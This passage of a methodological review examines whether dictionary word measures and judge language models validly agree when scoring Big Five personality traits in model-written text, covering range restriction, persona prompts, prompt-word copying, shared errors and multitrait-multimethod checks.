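If the trait itself varies less among a model's texts than among people, correlations fall even when a word measure works as well as before. Suppose that the loading and the size of the errors stay the same, and let u be the narrower spread of the trait divided by the original spread. A correlation of r then becomes

r′ = ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = .40 and half the original spread, the correlation falls to .20 ÷ √.88, or about .21, because the texts differ less from one another while the errors stay the same size.

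The same problem affects a judge model. In the earlier example, a judge and a word measure with unrelated errors had an expected agreement of .24. If the trait varies half as much across the texts, their correlations with it fall from .60 and .40 to about .35 and .21, and the expected agreement falls to about .075. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .24 at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 135 texts, but for a correlation of .075 they need about 1,400. With 200 ordinary chatbot replies, they would usually find no significant agreement, even if both methods worked as well as they do on human writing.

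The calculation does not apply if word scores vary little because the word measure no longer tracks the trait. In that case the measure's loading on the trait has fallen, and a larger sample will not restore the correlation. Researchers cannot tell from the narrow range alone whether this has happened, so they need other evidence about the trait. Many studies use persona prompts to widen the range, but this also changes what the comparison tests.

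### Agreeable or merely polite

A difference in average scores raises the separate question of what the scores measure. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, collected open-ended questions and human replies from 175 Reddit communities. They gave some of the questions to six models and told them to "behave like several social media users" and to vary the replies as if different people had written them. The prompt did not mention any trait.

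They then used a classifier to estimate the probability that each reply showed a high level of a trait. The classifier combines a neural encoder with a simple regression, so it is not a word-based measure, but politeness could skew the scores from either kind of measure. The table shows the average probabilities and how far each model differs from people, in standard deviations of the human scores.

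| Author | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| People | .309 | .512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .330 (+0.3) | .518 (+0.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | .354 (+0.7) | .493 (−0.2) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .376 (+1.0) | .483 (−0.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .400 (+1.4) | .476 (−0.5) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | .395 (+1.3) | .442 (−0.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .416 (+1.6) | .450 (−0.8) |

All six models scored higher than people on agreeableness, and all except Claude scored lower on neuroticism. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich connect this with training that makes models cooperative and "psychologically stable". They also found that the models' scores varied slightly more than people's, so model-written text does not always have a narrow range of scores. For agreeableness, the standard deviations were .070 to .087 for the models and .066 for people. Varadarajan and colleagues found the opposite, and the request for varied replies or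 the different classifier may explain the difference.

Many replies opened with phrases such as "I'm so glad you shared this". These could be signs of an agreeable character, but they could also belong to a register, the variety of language people use in a particular kind of situation. A shop assistant who thanks every customer is using the register of the job and may be disagreeable outside work. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich accept that their scores may reflect only surface style, and that their prompt may have influenced that style.

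Recent work shows that language models write differently from people even when the situation is the same. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared texts by seven models with human texts on 67 grammatical and lexical features in five registers. The models wrote each text from a description of a situation, such as a conversation or a news report. The baseline was the difference between two random samples of human text. The models' texts differed from human texts by more than this baseline in every set-up, including when the prompt contained human examples. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

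Other studies identify differences that affect word counts. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), scientific text paraphrased by a model has longer words and fewer very common words such as "the". *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found that a high share of function words in persuasive writing is a sign of human authorship. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that model edits removed the first-person voice from essays and raised their scores on LIWC's Analytic measure.

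A language model's writing habits could produce a whole personality profile. Based on the links Koutsoumpis and colleagues found between people's word use and their personality, a polite, formal text with long words, no swearing and few uses of "I" would tend to score as open, agreeable, conscientious and stable, whatever its author was like.

The shifts in word use vary with the kind of text. In the 2025 rewriting study, pronouns became less frequent in student essays and congressional speeches but more frequent in Facebook posts. Anger words became less frequent in the essays and posts but more frequent in the speeches. A fixed correction for "model style" that researchers worked out on one kind of text could therefore make the scores worse on another.

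Different tasks and classifiers do not always give roughly the same profile, as they should if trait scores reflected a stable character. Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, gave two small models the first half of student essays and asked for a continuation in the same style. Their classifier scored the continuations from both models very low on openness, and those from Llama 3.1 8B low on agreeableness. In the Reddit study, all six models scored slightly above people on openness, and a larger Llama model had the highest agreeableness of all. The tasks, models and classifiers all differed, so the cause of the contradiction is unclear, but it does show that a profile from one set-up may not hold in another.

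Classifiers trained on human text may also work poorly on model-written text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) found this for emotion and personality classifiers, and found that those trained on model-written text did poorly on human text. However, the prompts in that study had asked the models for particular emotions or traits.

A better test would have models and people write in the same set of situations and compare their scores in each. Suppose a model scores one standard deviation above people on agreeableness whether it is comforting a stranger, complaining about a late delivery or reporting a software fault. The demands of comforting someone could not explain the whole pattern, because the people faced them too. If the difference appeared only in the comforting messages, register would be the more likely explanation.

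Even if a model were polite in every situation, that would not show it is agreeable, because agreeableness also covers trust, modesty and helpfulness. Among people, polite wording goes with these qualities often enough to be weak evidence of them. But a model may thank every user and still refuse to accept a correction. To find out whether polite wording is evidence of agreeableness in models too, researchers would have to compare it with how the models respond when a user disagrees with them or asks for something tedious.

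## Word measures on text from models told to play a personality

Unlike ordinary chatbot text, text written from a persona prompt has an intended personality. If researchers tell a model to write as an introvert, they can check whether a judge model and a word measure both score the text as introverted. The third premise of the argument from agreement is that this comparison is hard enough for a wrong judge to fail, but most published comparisons are so easy that a wrong judge could pass them.

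### Stories by opposite characters

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 320 characters each. The prompts described a character by one end of each Big Five trait, such as "introverted" or "emotionally stable", and each model played all 32 combinations ten times. The models then wrote an 800-word personal story as each character, with instructions not to mention the character's personality traits.

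The researchers correlated the assigned traits with 81 LIWC-22 categories in the stories. They did the same for human essays from the collection that Pennebaker and King began, using the writers' self-reported traits. The table shows how many of the significant correlations in the essays were also significant in the stories.

| Trait | Links in human essays | Also in GPT-3.5 stories | Also in GPT-4 stories |
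|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |

GPT-4's stories reproduced 66 of the 135 links and GPT-3.5's only 42, although GPT-3.5 did better on extraversion and agreeableness. For comparison, if an assigned trait shifted a random half of the 81 categories in random directions, about half of the human links would appear in the stories by chance, and about a quarter would appear in the right direction. Some links in the stories also matched a stereotype of the trait rather than human writing. In both models' stories, conscientious characters used more words about achievement, but conscientious students did not.

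Five people then rated 32 of GPT-4's stories, one for each combination of traits. Individual readers were right 68% of the time about extraversion, 51% about agreeableness, and close to chance about the other three traits. Chance was 40%, because a rating of 3 on the five-point scale counted as neither high nor low. Taking the majority vote raised accuracy to 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness. Readers who knew that a model had written the stories did worse. For extraversion, their ratings had a correlation of .42 with the character's questionnaire score, compared with .64 for readers who did not know.

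GPT-4 also judged the stories and identified extraversion correctly in 97% of them. It may have picked up cues that people missed, but it had also written the stories, so it may have recognised its own way of portraying extraverts.

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) used GPT-3.5 to create only two kinds of character. The "creative" one was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open, and the "analytical" one was the opposite on all five traits. A logistic regression on counts of LIWC categories told their stories apart with 98.5% accuracy.

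The regression learned its weights from the same kinds of stories, so its success shows that the two prompts led to different vocabulary. It is no evidence that weights learned from people's writing would work. Because all five traits differed at once, the regression could succeed without detecting some of them. Even on a questionnaire, the two characters' neuroticism scores overlapped. Accuracy fell to 66% when the prompt also contained a story by the opposite character, presumably because the new stories reused some of that story's vocabulary.

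### Posts scored by a model trained on people

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, scored model-written posts with the Apply Magic Sauce API, an online service that predicts personality traits and was trained on people's social media updates. Its measure of extraversion was therefore based on human writing, as it should be in a check on a judge model. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

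Each prompt used a list of adjectives to set one trait to one of nine levels. For extraversion, level 4 included "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent", level 7 included "extraverted" and "talkative", and level 9 added "extremely" to each adjective. The researchers combined every level with 50 short biographies, which gave 450 prompts per trait. They had four models write Facebook status updates for each prompt. The table shows the rank correlations between the prompted levels and the service's scores.

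| Trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .76 | .85 | .84 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .77 | .79 | .84 | .89 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .72 | .77 | .81 |
| Neuroticism | .72 | .77 | .77 | .74 |
| Openness | .47 | .76 | .84 | .82 |

The averages run from .68 for Flan-PaLM to .82 for GPT-4o, about twice the .38 that Park and colleagues found between text scores and self-reports in people. The prompts spread each trait far more widely than it varies among people, and a wider range raises correlations, so the higher averages don't mean that trained trait models work better on text from language models. By the earlier range formula, a measure that correlates .38 with a trait would reach .63 if the trait varied twice as much, and .78 if it varied three times as much. With nine evenly spaced levels, even twice the human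 spread would put the highest and lowest levels about 3.1 standard deviations from the human average, and only about one person in 1,000 is that far out at each end.

A measure can also correlate highly with the nine levels without distinguishing all of them. One that only separated the lower four levels, the middle one and the upper four would still have a rank correlation of .91 with the nine levels, which is higher than any figure in the table. The results therefore don't show whether the service can distinguish a very extraverted character from an extremely extraverted one. Correlations within the upper four levels would be a better test of that.

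Serapio-García and colleagues also gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire under the same prompts. The answers correlated with the text scores at .67 on average, and the researchers take this as evidence that the questionnaire measures something real about the models' behaviour. But the same adjectives in the prompts shaped both the answers and the posts, so the two would correlate even if the models had no lasting tendencies of their own.

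### Three methods on the same conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) applied a trained classifier, a judge model and LIWC to the same conversations, which is closer to the comparison required for the argument from agreement. One speaker had a prompt that made it high or low on a single trait, and the other had no persona prompt. The pair made small talk, argued over a refund, agreed on which artworks to save from a fire, or discussed one speaker's distressing news. The classifier is not a pure word measure, because it combined word features with the output of BERT, a neural language model.

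The classifier's and the judge's scores generally matched the prompted personalities, and both clearly separated high from low speakers in small talk. On the artworks, the judge's scores showed some of the largest differences between high and low speakers, while the classifier's scores showed smaller ones. This may be because the judge's instructions described the task, while the classifier scored utterances without that context.

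Han and colleagues report 17 pairings of a trait with a LIWC measure in each of four tasks, and all 68 comparisons between speakers high and low in a trait run in the expected direction. They took both the measures and the expected directions from the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues. Choosing measures in advance is good practice, and *On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting* (2023) had done something similar when it used Clout to check for an authoritative character. However, the 17 pairings leave out some of the strongest links found in people, such as social words for extraversion and long words for openness, so the list does not show how often an expected link failed to appear.

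Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. The table shows how far the average scores for selected categories ranged across the four tasks.

| Prompted trait and category | High speakers | Low speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, positive emotion | 10.3 to 10.4 | 4.6 to 4.7 |
| Agreeableness, swear words | 0.0 in every task | 1.0 in every task |
| Conscientiousness, swear words | 0.0 in every task | 1.0 in every task |
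| Neuroticism, negative emotion | 2.5 in every task | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Neuroticism, "I" words | 5.1 to 5.2 | 8.6 to 9.2 |

The task made almost no difference to the LIWC word counts. According to these figures, an agreeable speaker used as many positive words in a quarrel about money as in a chat about hobbies, and a careless speaker swore as much when comforting someone as in other tasks. Yet when Han and colleagues had a language model rate the emotional tone, it rated the small talk positive and the dispute negative. They suggest that LIWC varied little because each trait relies on different categories. That would make it hard to compare one trait with another, but it cannot explain why the same category hardly changes from task to task. The persona prompts may have influenced word choice far more than the task did, or the counts may have been processed incorrectly.

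The labels on Han and colleagues' neuroticism rows may be reversed. Koutsoumpis and colleagues scored emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, and found that stable people use fewer negative emotion words and say "I" less. Han and colleagues list the same direction for high neuroticism, which their persona prompt describes as "anxious, moody, insecure". If the labels are right, the anxious speakers used fewer negative words than the calm ones, contrary to the human pattern. The LIWC results would also conflict with the judge's ratings, which were higher in neuroticism for the high speakers. If the labels are reversed, the results fit both the human pattern and the judge's ratings. A reversal seems more likely, but anyone using these rows as evidence of agreement should first check the coding against the conversations.

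### How prompt words reach the text

A model can pass any of these tests by repeating its instructions. Jiang and colleagues told the models not to mention traits, but still found explicit trait words in 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's. They excluded these stories from the human ratings but not from the LIWC results. Frisch and Giulianelli report the same problem in their stories, some of which contain phrases such as "as an extrovert, I am".

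Serapio-García and colleagues chose status updates partly because they expected models to reuse fewer of the prompt's adjectives in them. But "depressed" and "nervous", both on their list of adjectives for high neuroticism, were among Flan-PaLM's most frequent words when it played an extremely neurotic person. One update for high openness includes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is on the list for openness. "Depressed" is also a clear sign of neuroticism in human Facebook posts, so a model trained on such posts would probably give a higher neuroticism score to an update that copied the word from its prompt.

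When a model copies the word "anxious" from its prompt once, the anxiety score rises by 0.125 percentage points for an 800-word story but by 2.5 points for a 40-word chat reply. A judge model may identify the assigned personality from a single phrase such as "as an extrovert", however long the text is.

Copying works even better when the judge's instructions share wording with the persona prompts, as they did in the shop conversations by Nagao and colleagues. In the study by Han and colleagues, all 24 adjectives on the judge's scales also appear in the persona prompts.

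When both methods recover the prompt, they agree with each other whether or not either can measure a trait in ordinary text. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate with the prompted level at .90, word scores correlate with it at .80, and the two sets of scores correlate with each other at .75. The partial correlation gives the agreement that remains among texts with the same prompted level:

[r(judge, words) − r(judge, prompt) × r(words, prompt)] ÷ √[(1 − r(judge, prompt)²) × (1 − r(words, prompt)²)]

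The answer is .03 ÷ .26, or about .11. The prompt alone accounts for a correlation of .72, and the methods agree on little else about the texts. Reporting agreement within each prompted level, as well as across all levels, would show this.

### Finer levels and real people's profiles

A judge that can only tell exaggerated extraverts from exaggerated introverts should fail when the differences are small. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer questions in up to five sentences, with one personality trait set at a level from 1 to 5. GPT-4o judged the answers, and three people rated each answer in a subset of 288.

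The middle level was the most difficult. When the judge did not score a middle-level text as average, it usually scored it as clearly high or clearly low. Neuroticism was also difficult at every level, and the judge detected no sign of the trait in nearly half of the texts written for it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the judge's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.44 points for openness but by 1.77 for neuroticism.

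These failures may come from the model that wrote the text rather than the model that rated it. Several of the models wrote agreeable text when the persona prompt called for the opposite. A rating model that scored such a text as disagreeable would match the prompt but be wrong about the text. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAC* that most existing approaches cannot finely control the intensity of a trait. Tests that use graded trait levels therefore need human ratings of at least a sample of the finished texts.

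*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) used the HEXACO questionnaire scores of 290 real people as targets, which keeps the traits within a normal human range. The HEXACO model has six traits, five similar to the Big Five and one called honesty-humility. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 wrote a life story from the description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the questionnaire using only the story.

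The recovered scores had an average correlation of .75 with the people's own scores, and results were similar with other leading models as writers and judges. This is more impressive than separating two opposite characters, but it still measures how much of the prompt can be recovered from the story. Scoring the descriptions directly gave .88. For the same people's real conversations, correlations with their traits ranged from only .05 to .42, although the conversations lasted three minutes and the stories ran to about 8,000 words.

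Wigler and colleagues also report that nine of ten features of the stories, such as warmth and vulnerability, correlated significantly with the same features in those conversations. The correlations were small, from .13 to .27, and four of the nine had p-values above the corrected threshold of .005. The descriptions also drew on biographical facts from the transcripts, so the stories were not independent of the conversations.

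The study did not use LIWC or a trained trait model, but its results suggest what a word measure might pick up. The traits were related to the content of the stories but had almost no relation to sentence length or word count. For example, models' ratings of vulnerability correlated at .74 with emotionality, the HEXACO trait closest to neuroticism. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) similarly found that richer profiles could make the content of model-written text more like that of the people being imitated, but did not reproduce their individual styles. Word categories for emotions and social life may therefore identify the personality a model was told to play more easily than categories for function words.

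Wigler and colleagues argue that their topic analysis distinguished narrators who are still struggling from those who look back on a solved problem, and that dictionaries would miss this difference. They did not run a dictionary to check. One phrase typical of the struggling narrators was "chronic ever-present anxiety", and any program with an anxiety category would count the word "anxiety".

### Forbidden words and traits outside the prompt

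Telling a model not to mention its traits reduces copying but does not stop it. Molchanova and colleagues had raters highlight the words that revealed a trait, and 16% of the highlighted patterns came from the prompts. A filter that removes only "curious" and "creative" would also miss the related forms "curiosity" and "creativity", which raters often highlighted in texts written for high openness.

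Wigler and colleagues looked for copying by comparing every sentence of the stories, 2.3 million words in all, with the 60 questionnaire items, and found no close match. But this check could have missed phrases copied from the long descriptions, which GPT-4.1 had worked from instead of the questionnaire. In another check, two models had to pick the description behind each story from five options, with the biographical facts removed, and both were right about 79% of the time. They must have used clues other than biography, but those clues could have included copied phrases about personality.

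Copying is less likely to produce correct scores on traits that the prompt does not set. A judge that responds only to how pleasant a character seems would pass a test of agreeableness but would also rate agreeable characters as more conscientious. The 32 combinations in *PersonaLLM* would reveal this bias, because assigned agreeableness and assigned conscientiousness are unrelated across them. If a judge's conscientiousness scores rise with assigned agreeableness, either the judge or the writer is mixing up the two traits.

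Word measures also need to be tested for whether they can distinguish one trait from another. In Han and colleagues' data, speakers low in conscientiousness and speakers low in agreeableness both used swear words at a rate of 1.0, and they used anger words at nearly the same rate. These two categories could detect an undesirable personality but could not show which of the two traits was low. The Facebook model by Park and colleagues also distinguished poorly between these traits.

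A judge may be right to report a shift in a trait that the prompt didn't mention. Zhang and Ma warn that specifying one attribute can bring in others that usually go with it. For instance, a prompt that makes someone 65 years old may also imply retirement, poorer health and a different income. Likewise, a prompt for extraversion might also make the text calmer and more cheerful, and a judge that reported this would be right. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted one trait at a time, conscientiousness and neuroticism were the traits whose questionnaire scores moved most in response to prompts about other traits.

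Prompts that set all five traits make such side effects less likely, but models follow them less closely. GPT-4o's questionnaire scores for the lowest and highest levels of agreeableness differed by 3.59 points on a five-point scale when the prompt set only that trait, but by 2.44 points when it set all five. Researchers who use this design would need people to rate all five traits in a sample of the texts, to tell whether the judge confused two traits or the writing model blended them.

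## Whether word measures and judge models make the same mistakes

The last premise of the argument from agreement is that word measures and judge models make different mistakes. How closely they agree gives some evidence about this, because if the trait is the only thing that affects both sets of scores, they should agree by a predictable amount.

### The product rule

The earlier formula for the expected agreement comes from splitting each method's score into trait and error, with every score on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

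judge = aT + e₁

words = bT + e₂

Here T is the trait, and a and b are the methods' validities, meaning their correlations with the trait. The errors e₁ and e₂ are whatever is left over, so they are unrelated to T. The correlation between the two scores is the average of their product across texts. In that product T² averages 1, and the terms that multiply the trait by an error average 0, which leaves

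r(judge, words) = ab + cov(e₁, e₂)

If two methods make unrelated errors, their expected correlation is the product of their validities, so two methods with validities of .40 should correlate at .16. Researchers need about 300 texts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and even then its 95% confidence interval runs from about .05 to .27. If the same two methods correlated at .60, shared error would contribute .44 and the trait .16.

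Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) give figures that allow a rough test of the rule in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. They compared three versions of GPT with two dictionaries, LIWC and NRC, on 213 news headlines that people had rated for sentiment and four emotions. GPT's scores correlated with the human ratings at .56 to .77, and the dictionaries' scores at .22 to .30. Multiplying the two correlations for each emotion predicts correlations of .14 to .23 between GPT and the dictionaries. The actual correlations were .12 to .38.

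The top of that range is higher than the rule predicts, possibly because of shared error. Chance could also explain it, since a correlation based on 213 headlines can easily be off by .13. A third possible reason is random error in the human ratings, which makes the product too low. If the ratings' reliability is .80, the expected agreement is the product divided by .80.

Agreement between two scores from the same language model can exceed the product by far more. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, asked 374 people to look at a picture of numbered characters and say, for example, which one was most like them at work. GPT-5.4 scored the transcripts directly on each trait. In a second procedure, it picked out evidence for each trait, and the researchers turned that evidence into a cue score. The table compares both scores with the speakers' questionnaire answers.

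| Trait | Direct score and self-report | Cue score and self-report | Product | Direct score and cue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .46 | .45 | .21 | .80 |
| Agreeableness | .18 | .19 | .03 | .53 |
| Conscientiousness | .09 | .07 | .01 | .47 |
| Neuroticism | .13 | .11 | .01 | .53 |
| Openness | .14 | .08 | .01 | .33 |

For conscientiousness, the word-based and model scores correlated at .47, although neither was closely related to how the speakers described themselves. Unreliable questionnaires cannot explain this, because correcting for their reliabilities of .82 to .89 would raise the products of the two scores' correlations with self-report by about a fifth at most. The scores' shared differences from self-report are errors only if the scores are meant to predict self-report. Both may have described fairly well how conscientious the speakers sounded.

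### A bound for three measures

The product rule requires the validities, which nobody knows when a language model wrote the text. A third measure, such as human ratings, allows a check without them. If the judge, the word measure and the human raters have only one thing in common, then

r(words, humans) ≥ r(words, judge) × r(judge, humans)

With validities a for the judge, b for the word measure and c for the raters, the correlation between the word measure and the raters is bc. The product of the judge's correlations with the other two is a²bc, which cannot be larger than bc because a² is at most 1. Suppose that the word measure correlates .50 with the judge and the judge correlates .60 with the raters. The word measure should then correlate at least .30 with the raters. If that correlation is only .10, at least one pair of methods shares something that the third lacks, although the bound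 does not identify the pair.

The bound assumes that there is one common factor, that the three errors are unrelated and that no validity is negative, so researchers must first reverse any scale that runs the wrong way. It applies to true correlations, so estimates from a small sample can fall below it by chance. Contreras used it on 25 language models that had described their own responsiveness, meaning how far they adapt to and engage with users. The self-descriptions correlated with judge models' ratings at .53, and the judges' ratings correlated with people's at .59, so the bound implies a correlation of at least .32 between self-descriptions and people's ratings. The actual correlation was .18, but the confidence interval for the shortfall included zero, so a single common factor remained possible.

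Passing the test is weak evidence that the errors are unrelated. Suppose the validities are .60 for the judge, .40 for the word measure and .70 for human raters, and shared error adds .20 to the correlation between the judge and the word measure. The correlations are then .44 (judge and words), .42 (judge and humans) and .28 (words and humans). The last correlation is well above the minimum of .18, so these figures pass, even though shared error accounts for nearly half of the agreement between the judge and the word measure. A researcher who assumed one common factor would estimate the judge's validity as √(.44 × .42 ÷ .28), or .81, instead of .60.

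### What the two methods can share

Most obviously, both methods use the same text. If a normally calm student writes a sad essay the day after a breakup, the sad words raise the dictionary's neuroticism score, and the essay's sadness also leads the judge model to rate neuroticism high. How much the two methods rely on the same words varies a good deal. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared features that a language model found in people's daily texts with the matching LIWC categories. The correlations were .79 for references to other people and .65 for anger, but only .08 for anxiety. Averaging each person's texts over 15 days raised the anger correlation to .75 and left the anxiety correlation near zero. A judge that bases extraversion ratings on references to other people therefore uses much the same evidence as a dictionary. Harbison and Goel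 also found that judges kept some of their weak accuracy when given little besides function words and words about emotion and thinking.

Researchers can reduce this overlap by giving each method different texts from the same author. For a language model, these could be separate replies written from the same persona prompt. A bad day or a chance choice of topic would then no longer raise agreement between the methods, although lasting writing habits still would.

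Observers' stereotypes are a second possible source of shared mistakes. Human readers rely on cues such as swearing more than the cues' links with self-reported traits justify, and language models learn from text that such readers wrote. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with those of 600 people. The model's ratings correlated with the people's average ratings at .76 to .87.

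Language models also seem to learn which traits people expect to go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared how 385 trait scales relate to one another in millions of human ratings of fictional characters and in the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The two patterns correlated at .77, and the model's two main dimensions were social warmth and intellectual competence, as in older research on human impressions. The prompts named the characters, so the model may partly have recalled what people write about them. Without names, the correlation was still .64 on a smaller set of traits.

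Friends' ratings of Facebook users provide similar evidence. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) includes friends' ratings of 68 people. On average, these correlated at .30 with self-report and at .28 with the traits that GPT-4 inferred. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT's inferences correlated with self-report at about .29 to .33. If GPT's inferences and friends' ratings were related only through the self-reported trait, they should have correlated at about .10. The sample is small, but Park and colleagues' word-based Facebook model also agreed with friends about twice as much as self-report could explain. If the word model and GPT both share something with friends' ratings beyond self-report, they may well share it with each other.

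How much a word measure shares these stereotypes depends on how its weights were set. A researcher who picks positive emotion words as a marker for extraversion because they sound extraverted is using the same stereotype as the judge model. A regression fitted to self-reports keeps a word only if it correlates with the writers' own answers, which filters out some stereotypes. Fitting the weights to observer ratings brings the stereotypes back, but this is appropriate if the question is how a text comes across to readers.

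The judge may also have learned the findings behind the word measure. Articles linking "I" words to neuroticism have been online for many years, and judge models train on large amounts of online text. Learning a true finding would make a judge more accurate on human writing but less independent of the word measure. Model-written text may contain few "I" words because it is formal, and both methods might then wrongly indicate emotional stability.

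Judge models may have seen the test data. Harbison and Goel note that nobody outside the companies knows whether closed models were trained on the public essay and Facebook collections. Their own student introductions were private, which avoided the problem. The headlines that Rathje and colleagues used were available only on request, so GPT is less likely to have memorised the ratings.

Text length can also create agreement between word scores and a judge model's scores. If length correlates at .50 with the judge's extraversion scores and at .40 with the word scores, it adds .20 to the correlation between them, even if length is unrelated to extraversion. Turning word counts into percentages removes only part of this effect. For example, Park and colleagues' model also records whether a person ever used a word, which is more likely in a longer text.

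Judge models can respond to length too, so researchers should cut texts to the same number of words or control for length statistically. Either step can remove real information, because extraverts talk more. Length also does not always explain the results. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the link between models' self-descriptions and the judges' ratings of responsiveness remained strong.

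### Which checks are most separate

Researchers use many kinds of automatic check besides dictionaries, and some resemble a judge model much more closely than others. The table ranks five kinds from least to most similar to a judge model. The ranking is based on how the tools work, so a badly chosen dictionary could still share more errors with a judge than a good regression does.

| Check | Where its scores come from | What it may share with a judge model |
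|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Word lists that people wrote | The words on the page and the authors' ideas about traits |
| Regression on word counts | Weights fitted to people's trait scores | The words on the page and effects of topic or length |
| Regression on neural embeddings | The same, after a neural network turns the text into numbers | Also the associations that the network learned from large text collections |
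| Fine-tuned transformer | A neural language model retrained to predict traits | Also much of the way it processes context |
| Classifier trained on model-made labels | Another language model's ratings | The errors in those ratings |

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. The classifier that Sotto Porat and Rabinovich used belongs in the third row, and the partly neural one that Han and colleagues used falls between the second and fourth rows. A classifier in the last row is hardly a second method, because if the judge supplied its training labels, agreement between the two mainly shows how well the classifier learned to copy the judge.

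A tool can look very different from a judge model and still repeat its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two neural models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that choose from a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. When Jev was most confidently wrong, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The Decider is a retrained version of Qwen, a general-purpose language model, so it produces answers in much the same way as a judge model. These tests covered essays, chatbot replies and similar material rather than personality.

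Checks that are more separate from the judge model also tend to be less accurate. In Yang and Li's study, the average correlation with self-report, ignoring sign, was .08 for a regression on LIWC categories, .12 for a regression on embeddings and .20 for GPT-5.4's direct scores.

### Several traits and methods in one table

A single correlation cannot show whether two methods agree about extraversion or agree that a text is pleasant. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed comparing several traits and several methods at once in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below has two traits and two methods. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how well each score agrees with the score from a repeat of the same measurement.

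| | Judge: extraversion | Judge: agreeableness | Words: extraversion | Words: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: extraversion | (.90) | | | |
| Judge: agreeableness | .55 | (.88) | | |
| Words: extraversion | .35 | .25 | (.70) | |
| Words: agreeableness | .28 | .30 | .45 | (.65) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic tests, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Reliabilities should be the highest figures in the table. Correlations between different methods measuring the same trait, here .35 and .30, should be high enough to matter. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (.25 and .28) and between different traits measured by the same method (.55 and .45).

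The example passes until the last comparison. The judge's two scores agree with each other much better than either agrees with the matching word score, so the judge may be rating a general impression. The third comparison also passes only narrowly. If the two methods shared no error, the product rule would allow a researcher to work out how strongly the traits themselves correlate:

√[(.25 × .28) ÷ (.35 × .30)] = .82

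Park and colleagues found an average correlation of only .19 between different traits in people's self-reports. A correlation of .82 between extraversion and agreeableness is hard to believe, so scores from both methods probably reflect something broader, such as how cheerful the text is. If the figures of .25 and .28 were both .05, the formula would give a more plausible .15.

The matrix is less useful against an error that affects only one trait. If the judge and the word measure both treat exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion, this shared error raises the .35 and makes the result look better, while the rest of the table barely changes.

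The methods must also differ enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Serapio-García and colleagues used the matrix to compare two personality questionnaires that the same language models had answered. A model that describes itself misleadingly could do so on both questionnaires.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three of the criteria to six narrow traits and three scoring methods. Different methods' scores for the same trait correlated at .73 on average. Of the 360 correlations, 99% were significantly above zero, but only 68% met all three criteria. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always met them. Looking only at agreement between methods would have missed the problem with creative imagination, for which that agreement exceeded the correlations within a method in only 18% of tests.

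Dictionary scores and language model scores can also be almost unrelated. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared SEANCE, a dictionary tool, with psychological profiles that a language model extracted, and found an average correlation of .06 on the same trait. The paper attributes this to the methods producing different absolute values, but that cannot be the reason, because correlation ignores level. The paper also takes the low correlations between different traits as a sign that both methods distinguish the traits. But the same-trait correlations are about as low, so they give little reason to think that the two tools measure the same traits.

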